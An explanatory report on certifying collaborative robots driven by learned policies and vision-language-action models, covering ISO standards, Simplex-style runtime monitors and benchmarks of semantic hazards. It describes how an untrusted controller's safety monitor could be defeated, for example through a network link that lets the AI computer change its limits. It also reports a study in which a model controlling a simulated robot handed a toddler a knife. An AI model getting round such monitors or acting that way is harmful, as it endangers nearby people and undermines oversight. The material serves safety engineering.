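# Safety assurance for collaborative robots driven by learned policies and foundation models

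## How collaborative robots are certified and what a learned controller changes

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is an industrial robot arm used where people share its workspace. Most industrial robots work behind a fence, with a switch on the gate that stops them when somebody walks in. A cobot can stand at a bench next to the person who feeds it parts, because its control system limits its speed or force, or maintains its distance from that person. Sipes (2026), in *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025*, put cobots at just under 10% of the industrial robots shipped worldwide in 2025 and projected 16% by 2030.

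Until recently, nearly every cobot repeated a path that a person had programmed. Integrators have so far checked force-limited cobots roughly by going through that path and measuring how hard the arm would hit a hand at each point. Companies and laboratories now also run robot arms with learned policies, which are trained neural networks that map sensor readings to robot motion. Some of these networks accept instructions in plain language. A learned policy generates its motion afresh each time, so there is no fixed path to measure beforehand. Whether the old protections still support certification depends a good deal on what the certification covers.

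### Two protections that replace the fence

Power and force limiting allows contact between robot and person but keeps its force, pressure or energy below set limits. The arm moves slowly enough, and reacts to resistance quickly enough, that a collision does little damage. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) describes the aim as a robot that can bump into a person without causing serious harm. Speed and separation monitoring uses sensors such as laser scanners to measure how close a person is, and slows or stops the robot so that it cannot reach that person while moving.

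Both protections have drawbacks. A force-limited arm moves slowly even when nobody is near it. An arm under separation monitoring can run fast while it is alone, but its safety depends on the sensor that detects people, and it will keep stopping in a busy workshop. There are published limits for contact on each region of the body and a formula for the safe distance. Both protections act on physical quantities (speed, force and distance), regardless of what the robot is doing or why.

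The 2025 revision of the main robot standard replaced the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", because an arm that is harmless with a foam pad on its tip may be dangerous with a screwdriver bit. Sipes reports that assessors now have to judge the application and not the robot alone. "Cobot" is still used in catalogues and everyday speech.

### Who certifies what

In Europe, a cobot needs the CE marking, the manufacturer's declaration that it meets EU law, before it can go on the market. *Normative Safety Regulations for Collaborative Robots* (Geiger, Guadarrama-Olvera and Cheng, 2025) explains that machinery law sets broad safety requirements and a set of standards supplies the detail. On 20 January 2027, a new Machinery Regulation, which includes rules on autonomous machines and AI, will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive.

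ISO 12100, on risk assessment, is the most general of the standards. *Machine Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes the procedure. The builder first defines the limits of the machine: its intended use, its reasonably foreseeable misuse, its range of motion, and the people who will be near it. The builder then lists the hazards and estimates the risk of each from the severity of the harm, how often people are in the danger area, how likely the dangerous event is, and whether a person could get out of the way. If the risk is too high, the builder must change the design where possible, add protective devices where that is not enough, and use warnings, training and protective gear only for the risk that remains. All of these steps depend on the first, because a builder who cannot say what the machine will do has trouble listing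 what could go wrong.

ISO 13849 applies when reducing risk depends on a control system. It sets rules for designing a safety function, meaning a function whose failure would raise the risk of injury, and for showing that the function is reliable enough. IEC 62061 has a similar scope, and the builder may use either. Both machinery standards draw on IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry. Component makers use IEC 61508 more than robot integrators do, and they usually have their components certified by an independent body such as TÜV.

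When programmable controllers reached factories in the 1980s, many safety engineers doubted that they belonged in safety systems. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, lists the objections: software was less transparent than hardwired relays and harder to verify, its faults could stay hidden for years, and people could change it too easily. The first edition of IEC 61508, in 1998, set out conditions under which software could still perform a safety function. People now raise much the same objections to neural networks.

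ISO 10218, the standard specific to industrial robots, has two parts. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the robot application and the cell around it. *Warning! Explicit Content* (Nelson Shea, 2025) says a robot application includes the end effector (the gripper or tool at the tip of the arm), the defined intended use, the task program and the workpieces. Nelson Shea is responsible for technical compliance at the cobot maker Universal Robots and has long worked on these standards. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required only a few safety functions of a robot, while the 2025 edition requires more than 20. The new edition also incorporates ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 technical specification that held the guidance on collaborative use, including pain thresholds for contact with the body. The Robot Report notes that the specification's requirements for the robot went into Part 1.

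Universal Robots certifies all its arms to Part 1 and delivers them as partly completed machinery, because an arm without an end effector cannot yet do a job. The integrator, the firm that turns the arm into a working station, is responsible under Part 2 for the complete application and its CE marking. A factory that buys an arm and sets it up with its own staff must also meet Part 2, and Nelson Shea warns that many such buyers do not realise this.

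The maker builds safety functions into the arm before selling it. According to Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces*, the company builds each function to performance level d with a category 3 architecture, in which no single fault disables the function. The robot stops if it detects a fault in the safety system or exceeds a safety limit. The safety layer is this certified hardware and software, which monitors the robot and can slow or stop it regardless of the command it receives.

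The customer, rather than the maker, sets the limits for a particular workplace. Universal Robots tells its customers to configure the safety functions according to a risk assessment of each application, taking the stopping time into account, and adds that the robot's safety system neither protects nor monitors the end effector. The certified part of a cobot therefore works the same way under any program, but the customer sets its limits using knowledge of one particular job. Nearly all the difficulty with learned policies comes from this reliance on knowledge of the job.

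Part 2 covers only hazards from intended use and from misuse that the integrator can reasonably foresee (ISO, 2025). It does not cover sites open to the public, the mobility hazards of an arm on a moving platform, or inherently dangerous loads such as acids and molten metal.

### What SIL and PL measure

A safety function runs from a sensor through some logic to the drive or brake that stops the arm. Two scales express how reliable that whole chain must be. IEC 61508 and IEC 62061 use the safety integrity level, or SIL. ISO 13849 uses the performance level, or PL, from a (lowest) to e (highest). For a machine whose safety functions act often or all the time, both scales refer to the average rate of dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that leave the function unable to do its job. Lundteigen's two texts give these ranges:

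| PL | SIL | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| a | none | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| b | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| c | 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| d | 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| e | 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| none | 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Under ISO 13849, a designer determines the required performance level (PL) during the risk assessment from the severity of the possible injury, the time people are exposed to the hazard and their chance of avoiding it, as teaching material from Fraunhofer IPA, a German research institute, illustrates. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 also allows for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard. IBF Solutions, a machine safety firm, says that PL b is usually enough for these, but that the great majority of robots remain under the stricter rules.

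Performance level d, the level of the Universal Robots functions, means less than one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years of continuous running, for one function on one arm. If ten thousand arms ran day and night at the upper limit of that rate, that function would fail dangerously nearly 90 times a year across the fleet. Most of these failures would hurt nobody, because an injury also requires a person to be in the way when the function should have acted.

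The hourly rate comes mainly from data on components that wear out or break, and Lundteigen points out that it does not capture every kind of failure. A mistake in the design or code is present from the start and causes a failure whenever the right conditions occur. The standards address such mistakes by setting requirements for how people develop and test the software, and these requirements are stricter at higher levels. A neural network can also misclassify an image when no part is broken, which is a large part of why machine learning inside a safety function is so contentious.

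### How a learned policy produces motion

Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe the cycle these robots repeat. Sensors measure the arm and its surroundings, a model uses the measurements to select an action, a controller converts the action into motor commands, and the sensors measure the result. Conventional cobots use a program to select the action, whereas the newer systems use a trained network.

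The common way to train a learned controller is imitation learning. A person steers the robot through a task many times, by hand or by remote control, while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and commands. Training then adjusts the controller's neural network until its output for a recorded image is close to the command the person gave. This procedure includes no explicit rules about people, forbidden zones or force, so any caution the controller shows comes from the demonstrations.

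Simple imitation can fail when demonstrators do the same task in different ways. If half of them went round a bottle on the left and half on the right, a network that learns the average motion steers the robot into the bottle. A diffusion policy avoids this by learning the whole spread of demonstrated motions. It starts from random numbers and refines them over several steps, guided by the camera image, until they form a plausible motion that passes the bottle on one side or the other. Flow matching gets from noise to motion in a similar way. The random start makes safety harder to assess because it can lead to different paths in two runs of an identical scene.

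A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a learned policy, built on a vision-language model, that turns images and a verbal instruction into robot actions. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models*, trace the field's move towards backbones pretrained on internet-scale data. This pretraining lets a robot respond to words that were not used in its demonstrations. Some VLAs divide each movement into numbered steps and generate them one after another, as a chatbot generates words. Others use a diffusion or flow-matching module to produce smooth motion directly.

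Most current VLAs do not output a single action. They output an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions. In symbols, a call to the policy π at time *t* takes an observation *o* and an instruction *ℓ* and returns *H* actions:

π(*oₜ*, *ℓ*) = (*aₜ*, *aₜ₊₁*, …, *aₜ₊H₋₁*)

The robot executes all or the first part of the chunk, and then the computer calls the policy again with a fresh image. Policies return actions in chunks partly because the networks are slow. In *VLA-HWBench*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) timed 18 openly available VLAs on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor, a computer designed for use on robots. Without optional speed-ups, one call took between 77 milliseconds and 6.3 seconds and returned 5 to 50 actions. Their simulator executes 20 actions a second, so a model keeps up only if its time per call, divided by the number of actions returned (*H*), is below 50 milliseconds. Ten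 of the 19 configurations kept up. The slowest took 6.3 seconds to produce 0.4 seconds of motion. Better software made one popular model, π0.5, 7.2 times as fast. For π0, the predecessor of π0.5, *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) estimates about 19 calls a second on the same computer.

The joint controller on a typical cobot corrects the motors 500 to 1,000 times a second, or 25 to 50 times per action at 20 actions a second. These corrections keep the arm on the path that the chunk prescribes, but they use no new information about the scene. A robot that finishes a chunk of eight actions before the next call moves for 0.4 seconds on an old image, which at 250 millimetres a second takes it 10 centimetres. With a chunk of 50 actions, it moves for 2.5 seconds and travels more than 60 centimetres. Engineers can shorten this period by computing the next chunk while the robot executes the current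 one, but a person who reaches in while the robot is acting on an old image still has to rely on the safety layer.

### One task, taught and then spoken

Take a job that cobots do everywhere: moving a plastic housing from a tray into a fixture, where a worker fits a circuit board.

In the conventional version, the integrator guides the arm by hand to a few positions (above the tray, at the housing, above the fixture, in the fixture) and stores them. The integrator then sets a speed for each stretch, an opening width and force for the gripper, and a response if the gripper comes up empty, usually a stop and a signal light. The risk assessment covers the hazards along this path. The worst place is probably the fixture, where the descending gripper could pinch a finger against metal. The integrator lowers the speed there and uses an instrument to measure the contact force, then records the result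 for a descent that the robot will repeat in the same way each time.

In the newer version, the worker says "put the grey housing in the fixture". A VLA takes in a camera image, the joint positions and the worker's words, and outputs a chunk of actions. The arm executes the chunk, and the cycle repeats until the housing is in place or somebody intervenes. Researchers have already built a similar system for another task. *AI Robot Learns Post-Print Handling Eight Moves At A Time* (Stevenson, 2026) describes a FAIRINO FR3 arm that handles 3D-printed parts in response to short instructions. Its seven-billion-parameter VLA outputs eight actions per request and then receives a new image.

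The gripper may close on nothing here too. Gao and colleagues use just such a missed grasp as an example, and point out that the cause could be an outdated position estimate, an unsuitable grip or late execution. The program in the first version stops and lights the lamp. The VLA may produce a second attempt from another side, at another height, closer to the worker's hand. The integrator has lost sight of several things at once:

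| | Taught program | Instruction to a VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Path | The same stored positions in every cycle | New in every cycle, and possibly different in an identical scene |
| Speed profile | The integrator sets it for each stretch | It follows from the spacing of the actions, up to the configured limit |
| Grasp | Fixed position, width and force | It varies with the image and the training data |
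| Object | One part of known weight and shape | Whatever the network matches to the words |
| Order of steps | In the program, including the response to a failure | It emerges call by call, retries included |

The integrator still knows the arm's reach and payload, its tool, the layout of the bench and the limits in the safety layer, which are the same in both versions. Taught robots were not always so predictable either. Those that use a camera to pick jumbled parts from a bin have long computed a new grasp and path for each part. But an engineer chose the parts, wrote the planner and could state its rules, none of which is true of a policy trained on demonstrations.

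A VLA also changes the meaning of two of the four elements in Nelson Shea's account of a robot application, the task program and the workpieces. The program becomes a sentence that a worker makes up on the spot, and the workpiece becomes anything within reach that fits the sentence. The intended use, on which the whole ISO 12100 procedure depends, becomes about as broad as the vocabulary the integrator allows. The integrator can narrow it again by accepting only a few fixed instructions and keeping everything but housings off the bench, but this gives up much of what made the VLA attractive.

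### Learned policies at work in late 2026

Learned policies are now in commercial use, though most public information about their industrial use comes from the companies that sell them. *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the warehouse-robot company Nomagic runs a VLA in live warehouses and says that it halved the number of human interventions its robots caused. That figure measures reliability and is little evidence about injury, because a robot that needs help half as often can still hit a person just as hard. Many warehouse picking cells also keep people out of the arm's reach, so success there does not transfer directly to a bench that people share with a robot.

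There is less evidence from factories. A promotional article, TMTPost's *擎仓机器人30天极速部署欧莱雅产线，轻量化VLA范式突破*, announces a VLA robot at a L'Oréal production site after a 30-day deployment. *国产VLA用0.89B参数登顶榜单* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that FabriVLA, a small industrial VLA, topped a benchmark of 50 manipulation tasks with 90.0% average success. Failing one attempt in ten would be unacceptable on most production lines. According to the article, differences in equipment, disturbances on site and a long tail of rare problems separate a high score from steady long-term work on a production line.

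Some companies keep neural networks out of the control loop. In October 2026 the founder of MicroFactory, an industrial automation start-up, described a customer installation in which general-purpose language models generate the control plan and dedicated programs carry out the work. The account, in TMTPost's *通用大模型正在重做机器人的研发与交付*, covers a single project. If the program stays fixed once a model has written it, an integrator can inspect it and measure the robot's path much as before, and most of the difficulties above disappear. They remain when a network generates the motion itself, and people disagree about where safety should come from in that case.

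Some argue that the certified safety layer is enough, because it limits speed, force and distance whatever the policy commands. Critics answer that these limits don't address hazards of the task, such as a knife in the gripper or hot liquid over somebody's arm. Others want to make the policy itself safe by training it so that dangerous actions are rare. Some engineers would also allow machine learning in the safety functions, under suitable rules, so that a robot could detect people and judge situations better than today's certified sensors allow.

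## The view that a certified safety layer is enough

The harm a robot arm does when it hits someone depends on the energy, peak force and pressure of the impact. The energy is half the moving mass times the square of the speed, so an arm with an effective mass of ten kilograms carries about 0.3 joules at 250 millimetres a second and 5 joules at a metre a second. The peak force depends on how stiff the two bodies are and how soon the motors react, and the pressure depends on the contact area. Certified safety functions already limit speed, force and distance, and the physics of the impact is the same whether the command came from a taught program or a neural network.

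People who consider the safety layer sufficient conclude that any policy can control the robot. A small piece of certified equipment passes or blocks each of the policy's commands, so the policy itself needs no certificate. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 gives this view good support. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the standard describes force limiting and separation monitoring as integrated safety functions and requires PL d and SIL 2 for all robots above the weakest class.

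### Runtime assurance and the Simplex architecture

Control engineers developed this idea, which they call runtime assurance, long before anyone connected a language model to a robot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes it as splitting a control system into a primary controller that pursues performance and a mechanism that overrides it when safety requires. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about 1997. It has an untrusted high-performance controller, a trusted fallback controller, and a trusted monitor that switches between them. *S3A* (2012) gives the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity" and lists pacemakers and avionics among its uses.

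Hobbs and colleagues open with a case in which the untrusted controller was a person. In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot passed out in a turn of nearly nine g, and the aircraft went into a dive. A system called Auto GCAS predicted that the aircraft would hit the ground, without needing information about why the pilot had stopped flying. It then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the terrain.

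A monitor that checks only whether the limits hold now may act too late. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, but braking cannot prevent the crash. Engineers therefore define a smaller safe set, which contains only the states from which the fallback can keep the system within its limits from then on. *Certified Control* (2021) calls this set the recovery region and describes its boundary as the switching condition. For an arm closing on a stationary object at speed *v*, with distance *d* left and braking deceleration *a*, the safe set contains every state in which *v*² ≤ 2*ad*.

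In the basic algorithm that Hobbs and colleagues give, each control cycle runs as follows:

1. The primary controller outputs a desired action.
2. The monitor uses a model of the robot to calculate the state that this action would lead to.
3. If that state is in the safe set, the switch passes the action to the motors unchanged.
4. If it is not, the switch discards the action and sends the fallback's action, which for an arm is usually to brake.

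In symbols, with *x* for the current state, *F* for the model, *S* for the safe set and *u* for an action:

*u*(actual) = *u*(desired) if *F*(*x*, *u*(desired)) ∈ *S*, otherwise *u*(fallback)

Suppose an arm is moving at one metre per second towards a motionless hand 12 centimetres away. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 centimetres to stop. The monitor checks every 10 milliseconds, during which the arm moves one centimetre. It allows two more steps, which bring the arm to 10 centimetres from the hand. A third would leave only 9 centimetres, so the monitor rejects it and the arm brakes, stopping just as it reaches the hand. In practice, designers add a buffer. They must also decide when the primary controller regains control, which may be as soon as its actions pass the check again or only after a person presses a reset button.

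The proof that this works is short. The robot starts in the safe set. In every cycle, it either carries out an action whose result the monitor has checked or follows the fallback, which by definition keeps it in the safe set. The proof assumes nothing about the primary controller. Hu, Nakamura and Fisac (2021), in *SHARP*, state a version that includes people: if the fallback can keep the robot safe against every movement a person could make within assumed bounds, the switched system is safe with any primary controller. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proved that runtime checks can also replace advance verification of the fallback.

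The theorem applies to a model of the machine, however, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that its guarantee fails when the real machine departs significantly from that model. A recent filter for VLAs gives some idea of the gap between the guarantee and actual performance. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) built a filter that computes its constraints from live perception data and added it to π0.5 without retraining. Collision avoidance on a benchmark rose from 23.1% to 91.2%, a large gain, but the remaining failure rate of about 9% would be unacceptable in a safety function.

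A commercial cobot already contains a simple form of the Simplex architecture, with the safety controller as the monitor and a protective stop as the fallback. The controller mostly compares measured values with fixed limits and does not predict the result of each action, so the customer has to allow for stopping time when setting those limits.

Standards bodies also recognise this arrangement. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that ISO (2024) published with the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for designing safety functions and, as a separate case, non-AI safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment. A technical report sets no requirements, so an integrator cannot certify a robot to it. But the report does establish that a learned controller is not a safety component merely because it moves the arm, and its usage levels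 for AI build on that distinction.

### The argument and what would defeat it

Safety engineers often write such a case as an assurance argument, which states a claim and the premises it depends on. Here the claim is that contact with the robot will not seriously injure anyone in this application, whatever the policy commands, and it depends on six premises.

1. The limits bound injury. An arm that stays below the published limits for each part of the body should do no serious harm. A sharp object would defeat this premise. A force of 100 newtons on a pad of 10 square centimetres produces 10 newtons per square centimetre, while the same force on a screwdriver tip of a tenth of a square centimetre produces 1,000. With a VLA, the integrator may not know what the gripper will be holding.

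2. The limits hold for any path. This is easy to defend for speed, because the layer compares a measured speed with a number. It is harder for force, which integrators have so far measured along a known path. A new path that pins a hand against the fixture, or reaches a person in a posture where the arm presents more mass, would defeat the premise.

3. The layer sees people reliably. Only separation monitoring needs this. A person hidden behind a stack of bins would defeat it, as would one who moves faster than the designer assumed. Existing certifiable methods guard against this by assuming worst-case human motion at all times and restricting the choice of sensors, according to *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026).

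4. The layer is independent of the policy. The design in *S3A* puts the monitor and the fallback on a separate chip, where malware in the main controller cannot reach them. A shared power supply or camera could defeat the premise, and so could a network connection through which the AI computer can change the limits. NVIDIA describes a more deliberate link in its safety platform for robots. Cameras and an AI perception system watch a loading area, and when they find no workers there, separate safety logic mutes the onboard protection of a forklift. That logic runs on an isolated processor, but if the AI misses a worker, the protection is off when the worker needs it.

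5. Stopping is safe. An arm bolted to a bench can brake and hold still. If it has already trapped a finger, though, stopping keeps the finger trapped. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) points out that switching off a humanoid is complicated because it needs active control to stay upright. The designers of Auto GCAS met the same problem in the air and blocked its recovery manoeuvre during landing and refuelling. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, wants automation teams to define approved exit states for autonomous robots in advance, so that withdrawing a robot's authorization creates no new hazard.

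6. Nothing relevant changes after validation. Retraining the policy is supposed to be irrelevant, and Hobbs and colleagues count it as a major advantage that engineers need not repeat the safety verification when the primary controller changes. A new gripper, a table moved closer or a technician who raises the speed limit would defeat the premise. So might a model update after which the robot also picks up glass. The safety layer would be exactly as before, but the contact limits would no longer fit the workpiece.

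The Simplex proof supports only the second premise, and only for hazards that the designer has written into the constraints. It assumes accurate sensing, a working switch and a safe fallback. The argument is therefore strongest for a slow, force-limited arm with a rounded gripper that handles light, blunt parts on a bench with nowhere to trap a hand, because the arm's path then matters very little. If the job involves a sharp tool, a heavy part or a narrow gap, safety again depends on knowledge of the job.

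### Who holds the view and what it offers

Robot makers state this view most directly. Anders Billesø Beck, vice president of AI robotics products at Universal Robots, says the safety considerations for AI are much the same as for other applications. According to Beck, the AI's behaviour can vary freely within the limits the customer has set. Beck still wants a risk assessment for every deployment, and doubts that anyone can yet prove that full end-to-end models work consistently over the long term. That doubt is about how well the robot does its job, and the containment view does not depend on the robot doing its job well.

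Ando's *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics* divides authority in the same way. It calls the output of a VLA "a proposal, not a command" and would leave the final power to stop with a controller on the robot. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) also advise against making the foundation model the trusted core of a system, and they use Simplex as their runtime layer. Neither paper claims that the layer is enough. Ando holds that existing standards do not by themselves solve semantic hazards, such as an ambiguous instruction, and Zheng and colleagues want testing and formal verification alongside the runtime layer. Hobbs and colleagues likewise intend runtime assurance to add confidence, not to replace all confidence in the primary controller.

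Institutes and certification bodies are building services around the idea, which is weaker evidence that they believe in it. Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a safety architecture the institute developed for Hitachi to let industrial robots use AI-based control safely. TÜV SÜD and the consultancy Accenture announced in October 2026 that they are using NVIDIA technology to speed up independent certification in industrial automation. 财联社's *德企TÜV SÜD与埃森哲联合英伟达推进物理AI安全认证 生产设施投产时间有望提前30%* (2026) reports that plants could start production up to 30% sooner, but this forecast comes from firms selling the service and covers faster certification in general. NVIDIA also promises much lower certification time and cost to companies that build on its pre-assessed parts, though it gives no figure. Its position fits poorly with the view that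 a certified safety layer is enough, because it argues that traditional safety methods no longer work once robots leave their cages and that AI-driven safety has to take over.

The savings are clear even without good figures. A maker can certify the layer once and sell it to customers who run any policy they like. An integrator can switch to a newer model without changing the safety functions, which matters a great deal when better models appear every few months. Hobbs and colleagues describe Simplex as a near-term route to certification and point to an existing standard for its use in unmanned aircraft.

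A factory could end up with a robot that is cheap to certify but too slow to be worth buying. The speed reductions that both protections impose significantly lengthen a robot's cycle times, according to *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), and integrators have to increase the minimum separation distance to suit their sensors and risk analysis. A policy that doesn't account for the safety layer can reduce performance further. In driving simulations, Hu and colleagues found that a planner unaware of possible overrides triggered them more often than necessary and performed worse as a result.

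The main objection to the containment view is that limiting a robot's contact with people does not prevent all harm. A robot can stay within every limit on speed, force and distance and still leave a heavy casting on the edge of a shelf, and the casting can later fall on someone's foot.

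## The view that limits on motion miss the hazards of the task

The risk of a casting falling off the edge of a shelf is an ordinary entry in a risk assessment. An integrator whose robot handles castings would think of it and fit a lip to the shelf. Critics of the containment view accept that such hazards are old, but they object that integrators used to find them by reviewing the robot's program, and a robot that takes spoken instructions has no program to review.

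Moving slowly and gently does little to reduce the hazards of the task itself. An arm moving at 50 millimetres a second can still carry a scalpel past somebody's face, tip hot oil over a wrist, or press the start button of a machine while a colleague is reaching into it. It can also hand a technician the wrong fuse, which can cause harm an hour later in another room.

Researchers at Google DeepMind call the missing protection semantic safety. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, use the term for common-sense constraints that are "hard to exhaustively enumerate", such as keeping a soft toy off a hot stove or a wine glass upright. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the company's report on an earlier robot model, calls such constraints "innumerable". Even on a small bench, twenty objects and twenty places to put them give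 400 single moves and 160,000 sequences of two moves. A taught program uses one of those sequences. Most of the others are harmless, but if the robot takes open instructions, somebody has to identify the harmful ones.

### Which hazards the limits reduce

| Hazard | Example | Effect of a force, speed or distance limit |
|---|---|---|
| Held object | A blade, a hot part, a heavy casting | Partial while the arm moves, none once it drops the load |
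| Substance | Solvent, hot oil, a corrosive cleaner | Slight, because slow motion spills less |
| Surroundings | A power socket, a hot plate, a start button | None, unless the integrator has blocked off the place in advance |
| Sequence of steps | Switching on the power before closing the cover | None |
| Misunderstood instruction | The wrong part in the right place | None |

Limits on motion address the harm a moving arm can do by touching someone. Separation monitoring protects best against a held blade because it keeps the blade away from people, but that protection must be removed for a handover, which requires bringing the object to a person's hand. Force limiting protects less well against a blade, even with the lower energy limit that sharp edges require.

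When the hazard comes from a substance or the surroundings, the protection that motion limits provide depends largely on what the integrator knew beforehand. A position limit can keep the gripper away from a hot plate bolted to the bench, but not from a soldering iron that a worker put down a minute ago. A speed limit does not prevent a robot from pouring solvent into the wrong tray.

Hazards that depend on the order of steps are even harder to catch, because each step may be harmless by itself. IS-Bench, a simulated household test with 161 scenarios and 388 risks, checks whether an AI agent takes risk-reducing steps in the right order. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the agents lacked this awareness of risk. Prompting them to reason about safety made them safer, but they completed fewer tasks.

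### What the standard already requires

In principle, ISO 10218-2 covers most of this. The tool and the workpieces are part of the robot application, so the integrator has to assess their hazards as well as the arm's. The 2011 edition already required a gripper to hold its load after a power failure if dropping it would be dangerous. Supporters of the containment view, such as Beck of Universal Robots, can fairly point out that they never proposed skipping this assessment.

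Part 2 does not cover unforeseeable misuse or inherently dangerous loads such as acids. If a robot will pick up any bottle within reach, one sentence from a worker could take the application outside the scope of the standard the integrator used to assess it.

Some critics go further and call the standards themselves inadequate. Sharif (2026), in *Rethinking robotic safety*, objects that ISO 10218 is organized largely around the robot cell, and that methods such as ISO 12100 assume someone can bound the worst case and write it down. Hsu (2026), in *Physical AI commercialization's safety gap*, similarly argues that the existing frameworks suit deterministic systems in controlled settings. Sharif's point about the worst case seems right, and it is the core of the objection from task hazards. Sharif, whose company 3Laws sells robot safety software, offers a less convincing remedy, a virtual cage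 that expands and contracts as people and robots move. This might make separation monitoring much more efficient, but it is still a limit on distance and would not address the hazard of the wrong fuse.

### Tests that ask models questions

Much of the evidence on how often a robot with a modern AI model would do something dangerous comes from models that answer questions without moving anything. One example is the first of Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks, by Sermanet and colleagues, in which a model judges whether an instruction is undesirable in a given scene. The researchers generated many of the scenes from photographs and hospital injury reports. They also used AI models to generate "constitutions", lists of plain-language rules that go into the prompt of the model under test. With the best constitution, the model's judgments matched people's 84.3% of the time.

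Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which has three parts:

- 319 written scenarios, in which the model names the likely injury, its severity and the effect of a proposed action
- 287 generated videos, in which it also picks the last moment at which somebody could have prevented the injury
- 164 images with a constraint on the robot's body or task, such as a maximum payload, in which it points to the objects the robot may handle

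On the written scenarios, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 named the right injury 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at judging an action's consequences, and worse still on video, where GPT-5's accuracy was 40% lower than on text. Gemini 2.5 Pro misjudged the last moment to intervene by about 0.75 seconds on average. An arm moving at 250 millimetres a second travels about 19 centimetres in that time.

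The image part is the closest to an integrator's work, and models did poorly on it, pointing to at least one forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Mistakes about the gripper's shape and type were the largest group for Claude Opus 4.1, at 26% of its mistakes. For GPT-5 they made up 20%, the same share as mistakes about materials. Jindal and colleagues trained a model on only 200 extra examples, and it had a lower violation rate than any of the major models, so this weakness may not last.

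These scores date from September 2025, and newer models do better. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model card for a Google DeepMind reasoning model that supervises robots, reports significant gains in following safety instructions and monitoring for people. Alongside the model, the company released another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether the supervising model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, 2026). *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, considers such testing necessary but insufficient, because a good score does not certify a system or settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. People can also deliberately manipulate a robot's instructions, and a separate benchmark, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, tests for that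 (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance*, 2026).

Good answers may also be weak evidence of good behaviour. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first in text and then as controllers of a simulated robot. The models were nearly always harmless in text, but as robot controllers they often misunderstood their surroundings, and one of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so the 30% figure does not estimate a real-world rate. The gap between the two conditions is still a reason to give question-and-answer scores less weight as evidence about robots.

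### Tests with simulated and real robots

In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 75 simulated tasks in five suites. Four suites cover motion: grasping an object by a safe part, working with a person, avoiding clutter, and avoiding a hand that holds something. They trained eight VLAs on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations and counted a run as a success only if the robot finished the task without breaking a constraint. (*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) also scores success and safety separately.) The best model, π0.5, succeeded in 35% to 89% of runs, depending on suite and difficulty.

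Collisions explain only some of the failures. In the hardest tasks with a hand in the way, π0.5 succeeded in 51.3% of runs and collided in 10%. In many of the other failed runs, models hesitated until time ran out or moved the arm into a position it could not get out of. They also often grasped the wrong object stably, which is a good example of a misunderstood instruction that a speed or distance monitor would not detect.

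The fifth suite tests whether models refuse dangerous instructions. Cui and colleagues ran it on two vision-language models made for robotics, which received a still image and did not move a robot. RoboBrain2.0 refused 80% of openly malicious instructions and RynnBrain refused 56%. When the danger was subtler, RoboBrain2.0 refused 20% and RynnBrain 36%.

A low rate of dangerous actions can be misleading, because a robot may fail to carry out a dangerous instruction only because it is clumsy. *HAZARDARENA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with pairs of scenes that require the same motion and differ only in the danger. In one pair, the arm puts a power bank on a tray or on a cooktop. The benchmark has 51 risk scenarios in seven categories, derived partly from ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots.

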